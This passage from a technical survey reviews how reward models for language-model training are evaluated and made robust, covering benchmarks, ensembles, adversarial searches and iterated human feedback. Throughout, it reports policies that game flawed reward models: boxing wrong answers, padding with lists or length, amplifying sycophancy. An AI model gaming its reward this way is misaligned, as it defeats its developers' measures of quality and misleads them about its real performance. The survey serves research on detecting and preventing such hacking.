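Most published evidence about reward models is of the first kind. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the harder benchmarks. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and none overlap with 20 widely used tests of language models.

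A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well here if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the right answers. In self-training, a filter that always kept "red" would produce a policy that rarely gave any other colour.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in 2025 scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, where many other leading models scored below 50%.

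To test whether these scores predict anything useful, the researchers had a fixed policy write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests, and had each of 113 reward models choose the best. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. That correlation is strong, but best-of-16 is mild selection, only about 1.8 nats from the starting policy. Most of the seven tests also have answers that a program can check, so the result is weaker evidence about open-ended conversation.

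The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy to about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies. These reward models had started from a different base model than the policy's, or had been trained on preference data with different prompts from the PPO run's.

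Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is necessary for reinforcement learning but "not sufficient". They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. A benchmark score is therefore better for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones.

### What a given accuracy is worth

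Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the same link with controlled errors in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared a policy optimised against the proxy with one optimised against the gold model.

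More accurate proxies generally gave better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, and calibration, the match between a reward model's predicted and actual rates of preference, had almost no relation to the outcome.

The researchers also calculated what accuracy would mean if the only error were independent noise. Suppose that both quality and noise follow bell curves, and that a reward model ranks a fraction a of random pairs correctly. Wen and colleagues solved this case numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

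share of the rise in score that is real = cos²(180° × (1 − a))

Without the square, the same expression gives the improvement from best-of-n as a share of what a perfect reward model would achieve.

| Accuracy on random pairs | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rise in score that is real | 10% | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| Improvement relative to a perfect reward model | 31% | 59% | 81% | 95% |

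By this calculation, even a mediocre reward model is useful. At 70% accuracy, most of the rise in score is illusory, but the policy still gets more than half of the available improvement. Independent noise of this kind never lowers quality, and in the experiments the gold score didn't fall for some pairings. For others, with proxies of about the same accuracy, it dropped as selection got stricter, so one can't tell from accuracy alone whether a reward model's errors are harmless noise or systematic.

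A developer should test a reward model on the task that the policy will be trained for. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two also helped slightly.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

A reward model can do well on a benchmark but judge the answers of the policy being trained badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on comparisons between their own policy's answers, mixed in different proportions with comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges.

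| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All from UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half from each source | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% |

On a benchmark of other models' answers, the first reward model would come out 13 points ahead of the last, although it is 7 points worse on the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on the public data but not on the policy's answers guided the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Training on the mixed set lost almost no accuracy on the public data and gained most of the available accuracy on the policy's answers.

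Wen and colleagues seem to disagree. In their experiments, test sets drawn from the policy predicted the outcome no more consistently than test sets drawn from other models. This is probably because their reward models differed only in the share of flipped labels, which should make a reward model worse on all kinds of answers. Any reasonable test set would then rank them roughly correctly. Razin and colleagues' reward models were good at different things, so the choice of test answers mattered. Reward models from different developers probably also differ in what they are good at, as the trouble Malik and colleagues had with mismatched base models suggests.

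Testing the reward model on the policy's own answers is therefore worth the expense, though a random sample of them contains few of the rare answers that training might promote.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Changing an answer's form without changing its meaning can reveal reward model errors that the original test items do not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to items from the original RewardBench. Some are fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise through paraphrases, typing errors, or converting text to speech and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program, or by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. After each change, the reward model should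 still score the better answer higher.

All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. In the original benchmark's mathematics items, every correct solution gave its result in a box and every incorrect one gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%, so some of the models' apparent skill at mathematics came from recognizing the format. A policy trained on those scores could gain reward by putting its answers in boxes, even when they were wrong.

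The changes also altered how the reward models compared in accuracy. Of the seven that output a plain score, the most accurate one on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase each training answer automatically and penalise any difference between the two scores:

loss = (score(y) − label)² + α × (score(y) − score(paraphrase of y))²

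They set α, the strength of the penalty, to 10. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes, for a standard reward model and one trained with the penalty:

| Items | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
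| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the drops smaller, even for changes that look nothing like a paraphrase. But it also lowered scores on the original items by 2 to 6 points, and the standard reward model still scored higher on safety after the changes. Surprisingly, paraphrasing the reasoning items hurt the penalised model slightly more than the standard one, with drops of 5.5 and 4.9 points respectively.

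The researchers then fine-tuned a policy on the best of 64 answers as chosen by each reward model, which amounts to one round of RAFT. They also tried best-of-64 without fine-tuning. In both cases a judge model preferred the results from the penalised reward model, which won up to 59% of comparisons. This is unusually direct evidence that stable scores help filtering-based self-training. However, the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also generated the paraphrases, so the penalised reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences.

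Passing a test of this kind isn't enough to show that a reward model is robust. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass perfectly, and one that overrates flattery will also overrate a paraphrase of it. Developers should give most weight to failures on changes that the policy could exploit. For example, a policy can easily learn a format, but it is unlikely to start writing in look-alike Cyrillic letters, one of the 28 changes.

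Many newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so researchers can also check those reasons for shortcuts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose presentation went terribly. The judge model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points.

One study trained the same policy against each of two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

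Across all the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy alone had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's results. When they counted a choice as correct only if its reason also matched the reference explanation, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. Those higher figures look too good to rely on. They come from a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided what counted as a match. The two near-identical judges with opposite results are better evidence. They show that benchmark accuracy can fail to reveal even a collapse in training.

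### When accurate scores are too close together

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two answers it scores higher, but Razin and colleagues prove that the size of the gap also matters in online reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy gives a bad, a middling and a good answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly. But an online update changes each answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so the second reward model's updates are 40 times smaller.

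Their theorem puts a lower limit on the training time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant × (variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

The variance is taken over the starting policy's answers and averaged over the training prompts. In the example it is 1,600 times smaller for the second reward model, which raises the limit about twelvefold. The actual slowdown can be larger.

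The researchers confirmed this by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order, then training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on them. With these compressed scores, true reward, as measured by the original ArmoRM, rose more slowly than with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answers correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM's own original scores. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall.

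Multiplying all the scores by a constant to increase their variance also multiplies the noise in the updates, and it made no difference in preliminary experiments. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

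By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, even when its scores are close together. They leave open what happens with methods based on rejection sampling, such as ReST and RAFT. Most of the answer can be worked out from how those methods select their data.

RAFT keeps only the top answer to each prompt and treats all the kept answers alike, so it would keep the good answer and make the same update with either reward model in the example. The slow-training result therefore doesn't apply to RAFT, but the best-of-n result does, at least for the choice of data in each round. If the ranking is right, the policy trains on the best answer it produced for each prompt, whatever the gaps between the scores.

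Other versions of filtering do depend on the gaps between scores. With ReST's fixed thresholds, a cutoff of 0.7 would reject every answer scored by the second reward model. ReST's variant with a separate cutoff for each prompt avoids this. If developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward before ranking, as RAFT allows, the penalty can outweigh small differences in score and determine the ranking. When answers are selected at random with probability proportional to e^score, as in Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, those with nearly equal scores are almost equally likely to be selected.

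Close scores are harmless only if they put the answers in the right order, and a learned reward model's small errors are more likely to change that order when scores are close. Even so, a developer who filters by rank can focus on accuracy and largely ignore the variance of the scores. The developer still has to decide which answers to measure accuracy on.

### The top of the ranking

When a reward model selects the best of 64 answers to a prompt, its choice comes from the top 1% of the policy's distribution, as ranked by the reward model, 47% of the time, and from the top 10% more than 99% of the time. But only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%. A reward model that put the worst 1% of answers at the very top and ranked everything else perfectly would therefore be about 98% accurate on random pairs, even though nearly half of the answers it selected would come from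 the worst 1%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this observation into a test. They write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers at rank u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Weighting Q by the density of the best of n draws gives the average quality of best-of-n:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u from 0 to 1

The researchers prove that V can't change direction more often than Q does. Quality can therefore fall as n grows only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones somewhere in the ranking. Their main statistic is the average quality of the top-scoring answers minus the average quality of all answers. If it is negative, a top-scoring answer is worse on average than a random one.

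They applied it to 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. With the reward model Starling-7B, for example, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

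These results are fairly reassuring. Failures were rare, and plain ranking accuracy, measured on the same policy and task, was almost as good as the new statistic at predicting where a lower n would help. The spread of the scores, which needs no human labels, did not predict this. But all five tasks have checkable answers, and in simulations Gui and colleagues found a failing case in which the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A set of 32 answers also provides almost no information about the top 1%. As Gui and colleagues point out, no finite set of answers can show that a reward model is reliable under stricter selection than the set allows.

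Other work also checks reward models by optimising against them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models under best-of-n, with n up to 405. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model gave its chosen answers the highest normalised scores of the three, but a gold model gave those answers the lowest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, checks its rankings against results from both best-of-n and PPO.

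Developers can test a reward model directly for a particular fault, but only if they already suspect it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes such a test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. For each prompt, the researchers measure whether the reward model gives sycophantic answers a higher average score than other answers. They then divide the prompts into those where it does and those where it doesn't, and compare how the policy's behaviour changes in each group under best-of-n sampling and after reinforcement learning.

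Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, and best predicted PPO results when they compared top answers with middling ones. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so mistakes in ranking good answers matter more. Several rounds of filtering also move the policy a long way, so the same probably holds for ReST and RAFT.

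### A test to run before training

This suggests collecting a modest number of new human comparisons of the current policy's answers, most involving the answers the reward model scores highest. The developers sample some of the training prompts and generate as many answers to each as they will in training, at the same temperature. People then make two kinds of comparison without seeing the reward model's scores.

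A developer can test a reward model by having people make two comparisons. The first is between the top-scoring answer to a prompt and a random answer to the same prompt. If people don't clearly prefer the top-scoring answer, filtering will not improve the policy. The second is between the top-scoring answer and one ranked slightly lower, such as the seventh of 64. If people prefer the seventh, selecting the best of 64 is already doing harm, and selecting the best of a smaller number would give better training data. A developer who made only the first comparison could miss this, because the top answer can be worse than the seventh and still be better than a random one.

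With 400 comparisons of each kind, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell a 60% preference from an even split. With 100, it is about 10 points, too wide to detect a small effect. These numbers apply separately to each task or language that matters.

The judges should also mark serious faults, such as invented facts or an answer in the wrong language. If 300 top-scoring answers to different prompts contain none, the true rate among such answers is probably below 1%. Reading 300 random answers would be much less informative. In the three-answer example, overrated answers make up 1% of ordinary samples, so 300 random answers would include about three of them, while 300 answers that each scored highest out of 64 samples would include about 140.

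Using a judge model instead of people saves money, but the judge may miss overoptimisation that people notice, as a GPT-4 judge did in *AlpacaFarm*. If a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, it can replace most of the human work.

Passing the test justifies one round of training at the tested n. A second round can select far more strictly and could promote rarer answers, which a test with 64 answers per prompt barely covers. After the first round, the policy produces some of these answers much more often, so the developers can draw new samples and repeat the comparisons before the second round.

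## Can a reward model be made robust and kept so?

Remedies for an unreliable reward model differ mainly in whether they add evidence about the quality of answers. Combining several reward models makes better use of the comparisons developers already have, but models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. Asking people to compare the policy's latest answers adds evidence, but developers have to pay for it again each round. Developers can also generate extra training pairs automatically, with labels from a language model or from an assumption about which answer must be better.

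### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same answers. Its members usually share their training data and differ only in random details, such as the order of the examples, so some of their errors differ too. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

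mean score = average of the members' scores

worst-case score = lowest score from any member

variance-penalised score = average − λ × variance of the members' scores

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Here is an invented example with five members and λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
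| Good | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.69 |
| Bad, overrated by all members | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

When one member of the ensemble makes a large error, the mean ranks the bad answer above the good one, while the two cautious scores rank it last. But all of the scores rank the bad answer first if every member makes the same error.

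The cautious scores also need ensemble members that share a scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the lowest score may come from a member that scores every answer to that prompt low. Such an offset doesn't affect how the mean ranks the answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with these offsets by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

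Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained ensembles of five much smaller ones on its labels. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They used best-of-n with n up to 12,500. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 70% to 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither cautious score led to any overoptimisation in this range, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

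Under PPO, which moves the policy further, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty by itself had much the same effect as stopping early, so the ensemble was probably responsible for most of the improvement. Four or five reward models were enough, and ensembles still helped when the models were larger or had more data.

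Scoring with an ensemble takes more compute. In the earlier example of a sampling round, using five reward models instead of one would roughly triple the total. Averaging the members' parameters avoids this increase, because it produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one member. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried both approaches on reward models from successive rounds of training and found little difference between them.

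### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble helps more when its members make different errors. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and its sample of the pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size.

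The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same run tended to overrate the same answers.

On Reddit posts, an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it may have made some of the same errors because it was trained on the same data. PaLM 2, a separate judge model, also rated the ensembles higher, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did.

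Few developers can afford to pretrain five models for one ensemble. They could instead build its members on different published models, but in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward models sometimes worked badly when they were built on a different base model from the policy's.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds didn't prevent several kinds of reward hacking, which all their members rewarded. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and they were as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so a developer checking that data for a bias towards lists would have found none. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and gave fewer figures,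 which left less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's disagreement measures uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers in the training data. Far from that data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This helps explain why Eisenstein and colleagues are more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues. A gold-model experiment also can't detect biases that the gold and proxy models share, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and looked directly at how the answers changed.

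### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Developers can also look for a reward model's faults before a policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write answers that score well with the target reward model and badly with a second one. They kept answers that scored above the target's average for ordinary answers and on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. Each became the rejected answer in a new training pair for the reward model, and an ordinary answer with an above-average score became the preferred one. The pairs needed no human labels because the researchers assumed that such strange answers were worse.

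The assumption mostly held. The researchers attacked three leading reward models of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges checked around 50 pairs of answers for each model and confirmed that it had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of them. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Answers that got undeserved high scores from one reward model mostly did not get them from the others, so developers would need to run the search on the reward model they intend to use.

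Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. But their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike.

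In the same experiments, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold score among the starting policy's ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the adversarial answers. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but mild disagreement is mostly noise, and a variance penalty that acts on it may reject good answers at random. A filter that discarded only the answers with extreme disagreement might work better than a penalty on every answer.

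Adv-RM can only find answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it will miss the problem if both overrate long answers or lists. It can also find answers so odd that a policy in self-training would never write them. When Bukharin and colleagues simply trained a policy for three times as long as was best for quality, it fooled the reward model in fewer than one case in ten. Its answers were often good apart from small quirks such as too much formatting.

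*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a search for answers that a reward model scores too low or too high. REFORM takes a policy that usually writes good answers and, at each token, steers it towards likely continuations that the reward model scores low. This produces good answers that the reward model underrates. To produce bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM steers a policy trained on reversed preferences towards high scores.

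Answers that the reward model scores too low are a particular concern for self-training. A filter discards them, so they become rarer each round, and people who later review the top-scoring answers will never see them.

The researchers generated variants only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had ranked most confidently. They kept only variants that reversed the ranking and retrained the model on the enlarged dataset. They tested it on answers with padding, repetition, misspelt harmful words or changed capitalisation. On average its accuracy fell less than a standard reward model's, but it did slightly worse than the standard model on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These differences are small for test sets of 512 pairs.

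Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, since no search through text can find every failure. Their labeling also assumes that steering changes an answer's score without changing whether it is good. They suggest that developers could use the search to choose variants for people to label.

### Separating quality from incidental features

If the longer answer in most comparisons is also the more accurate one, a reward model can't learn from them which feature people were rewarding. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to resolve this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with a method called Crome, which adds two types of pairs to the training data.

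In one type of pair, the two answers differ in a single quality that makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists these qualities for the question, then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

In the other type, two existing answers are paired with an unrelated question. Neither is any use as a reply, so the correct result is a tie, however much they differ in length or style. With d for the gap between the two scores, the loss on a tied pair is

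−½ × [log(1 / (1 + e^−d)) + log(1 / (1 + e^d))]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Developers don't need to know in advance which incidental features are causing trouble, whereas to penalize length, for example, they must first notice that it is a problem.

The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench for three Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is a simpler method that adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts:

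| | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and it does worse on hard chat, where the bad answer is often well written but subtly wrong. A version that compares two answers directly reached 87.8% on average. On reWordBench, the test that changes an answer's form but not its meaning, this version was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 changes. Its accuracy still fell by about 20% relative to the unaltered items, only slightly less than RRM's 22%. Crome, like the paraphrase penalty Wu and colleagues tested, reduces sensitivity to form but doesn't come close to removing it.

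Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 32 answers. With 32 answers to choose from, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the standard reward model's in 22%. The ratio was also about two to one with four answers, so Crome's advantage lasted as selection became stricter. However, choosing the best of 32 answers is mild selection compared with several rounds of training.

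Crome does add evidence, but that evidence comes from a language model's judgment of what makes an answer good. If Gemini overrates confident explanations, Crome may train the reward model to overrate them too. The rewrites are also imperfect, since making an answer more accurate often makes it longer. The tied pairs are meant to cancel out such side effects, but they do so only for questions that neither answer addresses. Developers would have to test whether the reward model also ignores length when both answers are relevant.

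### New comparisons on new answers

People can correct an error that every reward model shares if they see answers that contain it. Iterated training lets them see such answers. After each round, developers sample answers from the improved policy, collect human comparisons of them, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Gulcehre and colleagues proposed something similar for ReST but did not test it.

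Wolf and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated judge, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, which provided all the labels. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the judge labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it.

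The first-round policy overoptimised severely, and its gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that divergence, and proxy and gold scores were much closer together. Improvements were smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version of the procedure tested.

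Wolf and colleagues tried pooling all the comparisons, using only the latest 1,000, and drawing a sample of constant size from all the rounds. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the others, which probably explains much of its lead.

The two smaller datasets were the same size as the first round's data, yet the reward models trained on them held up much better. This suggests that it matters which policy the answers come from, and that comparisons of new answers help more than the same number of extra comparisons of old ones. It fits Razin and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on the policy's own answers are more accurate on those answers.

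Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, neither an ensemble nor weight averaging clearly beat using only the newest reward model. With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case ensembles came close to pooling by the fourth round, but they required running several reward models.

These results may overstate how much iteration would help a typical developer. The first reward model learned from only 1,000 comparisons, so it had a lot of room to improve, and someone who begins with 50,000 would probably gain less. The simulated judge was also perfectly consistent, unlike people. But the test was harsher than one round of filtering, because 6,000 steps of PPO move a policy much further.

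### Restarting or continuing

Each time the reward model changes, developers have to decide whether to continue training the latest policy or restart from the original one. Restarting removes the bad behavior that the old reward model reinforced, but it also discards the progress made in training.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting the policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued became overoptimised in the first round and again in the second. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. The researchers attributed this to loss of variety, which leaves even an accurate reward model little to reinforce.

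They also tried a compromise, which averages the parameters of two models:

new starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × latest policy

With η = 0 this is a restart, and with η = 1 it continues from the latest policy. Policies that began from such averages improved steadily each round but did not catch up with restarting in four rounds. Runs that went badly wrong early still failed to recover. Averaging worked better with the larger reward models, which probably did less damage.

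ReST and RAFT both continue from the latest policy, which helps when good answers are rare because each round makes them easier to sample. A restart loses this gain. Since filtering separates sampling from training, developers could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by sampling answers from the latest policy, filtering them with the new reward model, and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original policy on the result. The new reward model would have to reject the bad answers that the old one rewarded, or the fresh copy would learn to produce them too. Wolf and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

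These results support at least saving a copy of the policy before each round. If new comparisons show that the last round made the answers worse, returning to the saved copy is safer than hoping a better reward model will repair the damage.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

Several methods try to adapt the reward model to the policy without collecting more human feedback. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) apply self-training to the reward model. For each prompt, they sample 64 answers from the policy and use an existing preference model to pick the best and the worst, which form a synthetic comparison. They then train a new reward model on an equal mixture of synthetic and human comparisons.

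The table gives results for Reddit summaries. The win rate is how often the best of 64 summaries, as chosen by the reward model, beat one from the starting policy, according to a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons:

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With synthetic pairs of two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
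| With synthetic pairs of best and random answers | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With synthetic pairs of best and worst answers | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs made the reward model slightly worse, because many of the labels were wrong. The best and worst of 64 responses differ more in quality, so the preference model is more likely to rank them correctly.

Pace and colleagues report that these synthetic pairs helped at least as much as the same number of extra human comparisons. Doubling the human data typically adds about 1 point of accuracy, while the synthetic pairs added up to 2.3 points. But the extra human comparisons were mostly of other models' answers, while the synthetic ones were of the policy's own, so the experiment doesn't show that a synthetic label is as good as a human label on the same pair.

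There is also a theoretical guarantee. If the preference model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, then as the number of samples grows, the chance that a best-and-worst pair has the right label is at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1, that chance is at least 80%. But the error must stay within ε for every possible pair of answers. A reward model that ranks a rare, terrible kind of answer at the top has an error close to 1 on some pairs, so the guarantee is useless. In that case, training a new reward model on the synthetic comparisons would reproduce the mistake.

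Pace and colleagues saw no such hacking with up to 64 samples. The synthetic pairs helped less when the original preference model was less accurate. Over several rounds of the process, the reward model became less accurate on human comparisons but better at choosing among the policy's own answers, at least according to automated judges.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. It updates the reward model continuously and gives it access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a new comparison. Training on these comparisons adjusts only the reward model's final scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states, which keeps the extra computation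 low. An added loss term spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt, which otherwise tend to bunch together late in training.

The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, an online method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The chat policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the summarising policy a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Judge models decided the win rates, which are adjusted for length in the chat column:

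| | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the scoring layer from the reward model's own rankings helped in chat but hurt summarisation considerably. R2M differs from this method in its use of the hidden states, and replacing them with random noise in the chat test cut the win rate to 25.4%. On a test set of preference comparisons, R2M's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 78.6% during chat training, compared with 72.3% for the frozen reward model.

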